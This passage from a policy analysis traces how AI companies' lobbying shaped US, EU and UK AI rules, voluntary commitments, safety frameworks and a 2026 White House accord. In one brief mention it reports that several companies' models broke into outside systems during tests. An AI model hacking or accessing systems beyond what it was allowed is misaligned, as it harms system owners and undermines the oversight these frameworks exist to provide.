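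### Open-weight models and the marginal-risk test

An earlier consultation produced a long official explanation, which the Action Plan lacks. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited comments in February and March 2024, received more than 300, and published its report on 30 July.

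Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, argued that openness helped innovation, competition and security. IBM, the Mozilla Foundation and many academics also defended open models. OpenAI was more guarded. It described closing the accounts of hackers linked to foreign governments, which it could not have done if they had run the models on their own machines. Some safety groups wanted limits on the most capable models because nobody can recall weights after publication.

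The NTIA judged these arguments by marginal risk, comparing open weights with closed models and with other existing technology, such as search engines. The estimated risk depends heavily on which comparison is used. Suppose that in a one-day trial, 20 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with help from an open model, 19 with a closed one and 12 with only a search engine. The open model adds one success compared with the closed model but eight compared with the search engine. A company that wants to publish its weights will prefer the first figure. But the closed model's owner can later block a user or fix a weakness, and the trial would not measure that.

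The agency concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models. Meta avoided restrictions, and those who feared catastrophic misuse got a promise of monitoring. That promise was less useful to them than it may sound, because monitoring can prevent only the release of later models.

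Companies probably didn't supply the marginal-risk test. The NTIA was already asking how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed ones when it opened the consultation. That February, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers, most of them academics, also published a detailed framework for assessing marginal risk. Meta's comment may have strengthened the case against restrictions, but so many others made the same case that the NTIA might well have reached its conclusion without Meta.

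Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In the Action Plan six months later, the White House wrote that the choice between open and closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer". It left out the NTIA's monitoring scheme and instead asked the agency to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Meta therefore got more of what it wanted from the plan than from the NTIA's report, though the plan gave much less explanation for its position.

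### Consultation after the plan

On 26 September 2025, the White House science office, OSTP (2025), carried out one of the plan's recommendations by asking which federal rules held back AI. Anyone could respond until 27 October. Richards (2025) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and strongly supported the Action Plan. By then the administration's aims were public, so agreement with them is even weaker evidence of influence than it was in March. Any influence is also harder to trace than it was with a single plan, because each agency decides separately whether to change its own rules.

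The White House's main actions on frontier AI in 2026 were an executive order in June and a voluntary commitment in September, neither of which required public comment. When officials don't invite comments, outsiders have no submissions to compare with the final policy.

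## Whether submissions changed European and British policy

Policymaking in the European Union is better documented publicly than in the White House. EU institutions publish successive versions of a law, and journalists and campaigners have used freedom-of-information requests to obtain papers that companies sent to officials during the process. Outsiders can therefore trace many of the companies' requests from one draft of the AI Act to the next.

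### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have banned a few uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. It had no special rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as GPT-3 that people can adapt to many tasks. Much of the companies' lobbying was about whether the legal duties should fall on the developer of such a model or on, for example, an employer that used it to screen applicants.

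By mid-2022 the Council, which represents member states' governments, and the European Parliament were both considering duties for developers. OpenAI staff met Commission officials that June, and in September the company sent a seven-page paper to the Commission and the Council. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, made it public in TIME. OpenAI had four requests:

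1. Exempt developers that rule out high-risk uses, check for misuse and take reasonable steps against it.
2. Drop a draft amendment in Parliament that would have made a system high-risk if its text could pass for a person's.
3. Let developers make safety updates without repeating the assessment that high-risk systems must pass.
4. Narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment, so that helping to write exam questions or job descriptions would not count.

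The first request failed, despite a good argument. Under the Council's draft, a developer that had ruled out high-risk uses would lose its exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out that this rewarded developers for not looking for misuse. The Council kept the sentence in December 2022. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains that the Council also left the decision on exactly which duties would apply to a later implementing act. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained that regulating general-purpose AI so broadly contradicted the law's risk-based approach. The US government had also objected, and Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reproduces its warning that the duties would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

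The second request succeeded. Parliament left the amendment out of its June 2023 position, and the final Act does not include it. OpenAI had suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules instead, perhaps with watermarks, and the final Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The third request failed; the Act has no general exemption for safety updates. The fourth largely succeeded. The employment category now refers to targeted job advertisements rather than advertising vacancies in general, and the Act exempts many systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks.

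"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME about OpenAI. That is fair for two of the four requests, but OpenAI may not have caused either result. It sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, but Parliament dropped the amendment. OpenAI did have other ways to reach Parliament, including seven meetings with its members in 2023. Council negotiators were already discussing a filter for minor uses in the month OpenAI wrote, so the paper did not start that idea, though it may have helped it advance. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the resulting filter, which depended on whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

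### The fight over developers' duties

The popularity of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). In March 2023, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of the Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in any month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). By June, Parliament had chosen a lighter approach. It created a separate category of "foundation models", whose developers would have to reduce risks with the help of independent experts and publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. OpenAI supported the new category.

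Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, calls this a success for the companies. It was a success compared with the March proposal, but a defeat compared with the Commission's original text, which had put no specific duties on these developers. Conservative members of Parliament had also disliked the March proposal for their own reasons.

The companies had better access than their critics. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' format, with a column for "Meta's suggestion". On 13 October, Microsoft argued for rules limited to the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for those models. Corporate Europe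 Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside knowledge, and the dates support that inference.

Technology companies gained less from their access to EU policymakers than Corporate Europe Observatory expected. In November 2023, before the final deal, the group wrote that the largest companies had mostly succeeded in preventing requirements for foundation models. In December, negotiators agreed on documentation and copyright duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Google had asked negotiators to reject this extra tier of rules. Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed disclosing copyrighted training material, but developers must publish a summary of their training data. Google and Microsoft had wanted to limit transparency rules to deepfakes, or to images, audio and video, but the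 AI Act's rules also cover chatbots.

Microsoft did better on two smaller points. It had asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and the Act lets developers do the testing themselves. It had also asked for a focus on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact, and the Act requires developers to document energy use but not wider environmental effects.

The most effective corporate pressure may have come from much smaller European companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to the start-up Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European large language models. He also helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies. France then opposed binding rules for foundation models, and was joined by Italy and by Germany, where the start-up Aleph Alpha is based. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting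 over the issue.

Mistral had about eighteen employees at the time, so its influence can hardly have come from the size of its policy team. France wanted a national AI champion and Mistral was the obvious candidate, which makes it difficult to separate the company's wishes from the government's. The three governments lost the main argument, and the binding duties survived. Many open models received lighter duties, which suited Mistral because it published some of its weights.

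### Drafting the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to deal with "systemic risks" but gives little detail. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies that detail. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show compliance in some other way.

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, to chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk identification, technical safeguards, and governance. The chairs published drafts of the Code in November, December and March, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. About 1,000 people could take part in the working groups and plenary meetings. The companies whose models the Code would cover were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs.

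Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl based their April 2025 charge of privileged access on those workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with participants and on confidential lobbying papers. In the large meetings, participants had to submit questions through an online platform and vote on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves and could respond to a speaker only with an emoji. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing that only minor changes were still possible.

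The Commission had explained at the start that developers would get workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to them. It had also promised to share the minutes with everyone but, according to the groups' sources, did not. It did not answer the two groups' questions before they published. The chairs presented each new draft as a response to feedback from all kinds of participants. Companies had the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German lobbying register, objected that members of civil society were leading the working groups. Developers were indeed a small minority of the nearly 400 approved organisations, but a company that can discuss a clause with the person drafting it doesn't need many seats in a plenary to have influence.

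Campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission hired to help run the process, and complained to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of the firms, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. This gave them some control over what the chairs read, but there is no evidence that they slanted it.

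### Three provisions from draft to draft

The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. In confidential papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that assessing this risk should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated.

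There was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. The counterargument is that if thousands of employers use one model, an applicant can face the same bias everywhere. A group of members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act sided with the critics and expressed "grave concern" about the drafts, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The final Code still left discrimination off the compulsory list, which names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The critics did regain a little, because signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks.

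The companies gained more on copyright. The second draft required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. The third required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and the final Code has no such measure. But the chairs tightened the rules on what models produce. The third draft required reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, and the final Code requires appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against it.

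External evaluation is the best counterexample to the claim of regulatory capture. Companies had resisted it since 2023, when Microsoft asked for the reference to independent experts to be removed from the Act. Developers kept the requirement out of the Act, but the chairs put it into the Code, which explains how to comply with the Act. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate it, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Both exceptions leave room for abuse.

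Companies could also influence the Code by threatening not to sign it. One civil society participant said that without their signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede enough to get them. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided a day after publication. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral then signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code went far beyond the Act, although the chairs had already weakened several provisions Meta disliked.

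Euronews (2025) reports that the US government also pressed the Commission, sending a letter opposing the Code through its mission to the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Nobody has published a record of those last conversations, so the changes between the third draft and the final Code are harder to explain than the earlier ones.

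### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman rejected any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

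The consultation record is limited for a change of this size. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) reports 718 responses to three consultations in the spring, but these were about AI adoption, cybersecurity and data, with some questions on simplification. A call for evidence on the wider digital package received 513 more responses and closed on 14 October, 36 days before the proposal appeared. A panel of small businesses supplied another 106. The Commission also mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" but does not say in the proposal whom it met. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real options to compare.

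Campaigners believed industry had influenced the package. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) describes it as backed by powerful corporations. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the companies' lobbying positions. The five largest American technology companies spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

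But the Commission had another reason for the delay. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to meet the high-risk rules, and the standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard. A government with no interest in pleasing industry might well have postponed the rules too. (Large companies also supply many of the people who write such standards. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that those companies dominated the work, but that is not evidence that they slowed it down.)

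The adopted law differs from the Commission's proposal in ways that a simple account of lobbying would not predict. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had also wanted to relieve companies of their duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The final law keeps a duty, but only to take measures that support such knowledge. Developers of generative AI systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, less time than the Commission had proposed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a new ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs and an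 exemption for machinery from direct application of the Act. The exemption benefited manufacturers but did little for developers of frontier models.

Under the AI Act, a company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it falls into a high-risk category. Parliament wanted companies to notify the authorities when they did this. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that companies keep the assessment themselves and show it to officials on request. The 2024 Act went further than Microsoft wanted, requiring companies to register such systems in a public database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration and keeping the internal assessment, which was almost exactly what Microsoft had wanted. Parliament and the Council restored the registration in 2026 but required less information. Looking only at the Commission's proposal would therefore have suggested that Microsoft had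 succeeded.

Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Critics disagree about its effect. Amnesty International feared a serious loss of rights, whereas Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU had only bought time. Raposo's description fits frontier developers better. Their duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned, although some companies had asked for a pause, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties began a year later.

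### Copyright in Britain

The AI companies did not win easily in the British consultation on copyright and AI, even though the government wanted AI investment, had a large majority in the House of Commons and said at the outset that it preferred to change copyright law in the companies' favour.

British law does not generally let a company copy protected works to train a commercial model without permission. A Conservative government proposed a broad exception in 2022 and dropped it the next year after the creative industries objected. In December 2024 the Labour government set out four options:

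- leave the law alone
- require licences in all cases
- allow AI training on any work that a company can lawfully access
- allow it unless the copyright owner opts out, and make developers disclose more about what they use

It preferred the last of these.

The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with more than 11,500 responses. In a progress statement that December, the government reported that about 88% of those who answered its online survey wanted licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change, 3% backed the government's preferred option, and 0.5% wanted the broad exception. These figures show which side had organised, but they are weak evidence of public opinion because respondents chose to take part and many were creators with a direct interest.

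OpenAI and Google did not support the government's option either. OpenAI told the government that opt-outs had proved hard to put into practice in the EU, and asked for the broad exception. Google argued that training on the open web should be free, said that publishers could already block the software that collects web pages, and warned against excessive disclosure rules. This put both companies among the one in 200 respondents who favoured the broad exception. They also had other ways to make their case, and the *Guardian* later reported, from official records, that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had dined with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March and April 2025, soon after the consultation closed.

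The creative industries made their case in public. On the last day of the consultation, newspapers across the country carried the same "Make It Fair" message on their front pages, and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of silent recordings in protest. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, used a data bill then before Parliament to propose that AI companies disclose the works they train on. The Lords voted for versions of this several times, but the Commons rejected each one. By the time the bill became law in June 2025, ministers had agreed only to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright within nine months. In the report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law.

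The companies' private access did not get them the exception or even save the compromise. The creative industries had not won the disclosure law they wanted either. The stalemate harms AI companies less than it seems, because they can train their models in countries with looser rules and still sell them in Britain, while a musician who thinks a company has used her songs gains nothing from the delay.

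### Visibility, opposition and technical detail

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies tend to win when voters pay little attention to an issue, and lose much of their advantage when it becomes prominent. The British case fits this argument because anyone can understand a complaint that companies are using songs without paying for them, and famous musicians were making it. The reclassification of discrimination in the Code of Practice fits too, because people could object in time only if they knew that the draft contained two lists of risks and that moving a risk from one to the other changed what developers had to do.

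But public attention alone is not enough. Nearly all the individuals who commented on the AI Action Plan also raised copyright, yet the plan did not mention it. British creators were an industry with its own trade associations and lobbyists. They also had support from newspapers that owned copyrights themselves, and allies in a chamber that could delay a bill. Their success in blocking the exception is therefore weak evidence that the public can stop AI companies when no other business has money at stake. Nobody ran a comparable campaign about discrimination by general-purpose models.

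Organised copyright owners did not always succeed either. Writers and publishers took part in drafting the EU Code but still lost the measure on third-party datasets. Their legal position was weaker than that of British copyright owners, because the EU had already allowed commercial data mining, with an opt-out, in 2019. They were also arguing about phrases such as "reasonable efforts", in a process that most newspapers ignored.

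Technical difficulty does not always help companies, however. External evaluation is among the most technical subjects in AI policy, and the developers did not get what they wanted on it. Independent experts drafted the code, and several of them knew the subject as well as the companies did. This supports the case for giving governments their own expertise, although a few provisions in one voluntary code are limited evidence.

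The outcome also depended on whether legislators could amend the text after the companies had made their case. Parliament and the Council could amend the Digital Omnibus, and they restored the public register even though few people outside Brussels had heard of it. No legislature could amend the Code of Practice line by line, so when its chairs moved discrimination to the optional list, members of Parliament could respond only by letter.

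## Who wrote the voluntary commitments

Legislators don't vote on voluntary commitments, and companies and governments rarely publish the drafts. To work out who wrote one, outsiders have to compare the final text with what companies were already doing and rely on what participants tell reporters. These sources only partly show who wrote the commitments of 2023 and 2024, but reporters have identified a main author of the September 2026 accord.

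### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House. They would:

- test models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- make it easier for outsiders to report flaws
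- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models could do and where they failed
- research harms to society, such as bias
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The government started the process. Vice President Harris called in the heads of four companies that May, and OpenAI later described the commitments as "coordinated by the White House". Neither side published drafts, so outsiders can't tell which company asked for which words. Some of the wording suited particular companies. For example, the security promise covered only "unreleased" weights, and Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before the commitments were announced. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so no company had to change a product already on sale.

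Much of the list described what companies already did, at least the leading ones. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 and published an account of the model's risks in March. In April it began paying people who reported security bugs. The promises on labelling and sharing information went beyond existing practice.

The companies promised to "establish or join a forum" where they would share information and develop safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that later filed its own response on the AI Action Plan. Five days is too short to set up such a body, so the four companies had almost certainly agreed on it before they signed the commitments. Either officials wrote an existing company plan into the text, or the companies had prepared for a request they knew was coming. Amazon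 and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's members did not sign a formal agreement to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities until March 2025, about 20 months after the original promise.

Eight more companies made the same commitments in September 2023, and Apple did so in July 2024. Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned part of the list into law by requiring developers of the largest future models to report their safety tests and security measures to the government. The companies had said their commitments would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The commitments remained in place after Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

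### Thresholds at Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a company explains which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

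Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it could reduce them. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. In the 2023 list, no company had promised to stop anything.

Governments proposed the Seoul text and presented it as their own achievement, but they negotiated it with the companies in private, and three of the signatories already had the kind of framework it called for. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind four days before the announcement. These three were promising to continue an existing practice, while most of the other signatories were taking on a new duty.

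### From company policy to state law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had a test for whether a model had reached it and a list of safeguards the company then needed. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training larger models or hold back the release.

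A nonprofit also contributed to the idea. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, which tested models and later became METR, for its help with the policy, and ARC Evals published its own explanation of such policies a week later. It is still fair to call Anthropic the first to adopt one.

Governments then took up the idea. Before the Bletchley summit, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas. Her department also published a guide to emerging good practice. One of the nine areas was called "responsible capability scaling", which is one word different from the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The table shows how the idea developed after that.

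| Step | Matching words | Did the duty grow stronger or weaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Starting point: one company's promise to itself and the public |
| British request and guide, October 2023 | "Responsible Capability Scaling" | Weaker: a list of practices to consider, though for many companies |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Stronger: 16 companies and a deadline, but no penalty |
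| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | go ahead only if risks are "determined to be acceptable" | Stronger: a regulator can check and, from August 2026, fine |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "write, implement, comply with" a framework | Mixed: fines of up to $1 million, but no duty to stop |

The matching wording is good evidence that the later texts drew on the earlier ones, since few people spoke of capability thresholds for AI companies before 2023. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic caused the later steps, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, and British officials had their own reasons to want something companies would sign.

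At two of the steps, lawmakers or independent drafters also added requirements that no company had volunteered. Under the EU Code, a signatory must give its framework to the Commission's AI Office, arrange the outside evaluations that developers had resisted, and report on a model before putting it on the market. The signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can set lenient ones and meet them, but it has to defend them to a regulator.

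California's SB 53 is stricter about honesty than about safety. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses, follow its own framework and tell the truth about doing so, but the state can't fine it for choosing weak thresholds. The law also gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, with a much shorter limit when lives are at immediate risk. Anthropic had asked for 15 days in 2024, when legislators kept SB 1047's limit at 72 hours. Anyone who counted Anthropic's successes only up to SB 1047 would have recorded this request as a failure.

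In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, the promise that had started the sequence. In the new version of its policy, it promised regular public reports on risk instead, and distinguished between what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

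Kaplan reasonably argues that a pause by one careful company may only let a careless one take the lead. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a commitment that lapses once competition becomes intense gives little protection in the circumstances it was meant for.

Neither California nor the Seoul signatories could prevent the change. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had also written a separate document to comply with the law, which left its scaling policy voluntary. The change is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it can't control. Anthropic could correctly answer that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, which is the main weakness of those commitments.

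### Whether companies kept their promises

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and checked each company's public disclosures against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero in that area.

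That last figure is based only on what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would score the same as one with no security. Publishing the details of a defence can also help attackers. A low score therefore shows that the public can't verify the promise, which is a serious fault in a public promise, but it doesn't show that the company broke it. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

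The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others released their first frameworks in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and it is unlikely that so many finished at the same time by coincidence. By that spring METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The other eight signatories had missed the one deadline in the text, and xAI had produced only a draft.

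*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria fell into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and assigning responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

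The researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have had decades to work out how to estimate failure rates. The Seoul commitments required much less, so a low score does not mean a company breached them. However, one of the most common gaps was that companies did not say at what level of capability they would stop development, even though stopping was the most demanding thing they had promised in Seoul.

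In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without the usual safety test report, and published a short one only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company said it was meeting them. It could say so partly because the commitments required transparency but set no deadline for publishing test reports, and because the signatories had named nobody to settle such disputes.

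### A framework the public can't read

Washington returned to voluntary testing in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review before release, 17 months after revoking Biden's order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats the new scheme as a continuation of the 2023 commitments, now directed at cybersecurity and national security. An earlier draft had a much longer review period, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The companies wanted quick releases, but officials were also fighting over who would run the review, so the shorter period is not clear evidence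 of lobbying.

Officials spent July negotiating with the companies over details such as benchmarks, timelines and who could use a new model at home and abroad. The Office of the National Cyber Director gave a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three sent back joint edits, according to a report in The Information summarised in 杨's *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*. This is much better access than consultations provide; respondents to the one on the AI Action Plan saw no draft. Nobody has published the edits, so what they changed is unknown.

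On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to a handful of companies, which agreed to it. Officials decided not to publish it, and it was still secret in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Outsiders know about its contents only from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.

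Models with open weights appear to fall outside the framework. That might help smaller developers by giving them fewer obligations, but some feared it would hurt them because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". If they are right, the framework would be a barrier to entry of the kind Stigler described, even though it is voluntary and even if the favoured companies did not seek that effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, both attacked the secrecy.

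The arrangement may also have been less than voluntary, as *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted before the framework was complete. In June the administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The companies helped to write the framework, but the government had already shown that it could take their products off the market, and a developer that had watched this happen would think hard before declining a voluntary review.

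### The September 2026 accord

Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, where he and six of them signed a one-page text. It is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI, and is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

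The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. The previous week he had sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, and their conversation led to the accord, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed this account to Politico, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico, but Zuckerberg had told reporters that the industry's leaders drafted the principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in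 *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
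2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

Companies should also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the document as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

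Zuckerberg and Huang signed, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments, so the accord covered fewer of the big American firms than those commitments did.

Banks and listed companies have long had the same four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the reports. Much of this was also familiar in AI. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had accepted outside evaluation when they signed the safety chapter of the EU Code. A promise of outside audits was a bigger change for Meta, which had refused to sign the Code.

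Under the EU Code, outsiders evaluate the model itself, whereas under the accord they assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer's only control against misuse is a filter meant to catch half of all requests for help with a cyberattack. If the filter catches half, an auditor could report that it works as intended, even though the other half get through. A good auditor would object to such a low target, but the accord doesn't require it.

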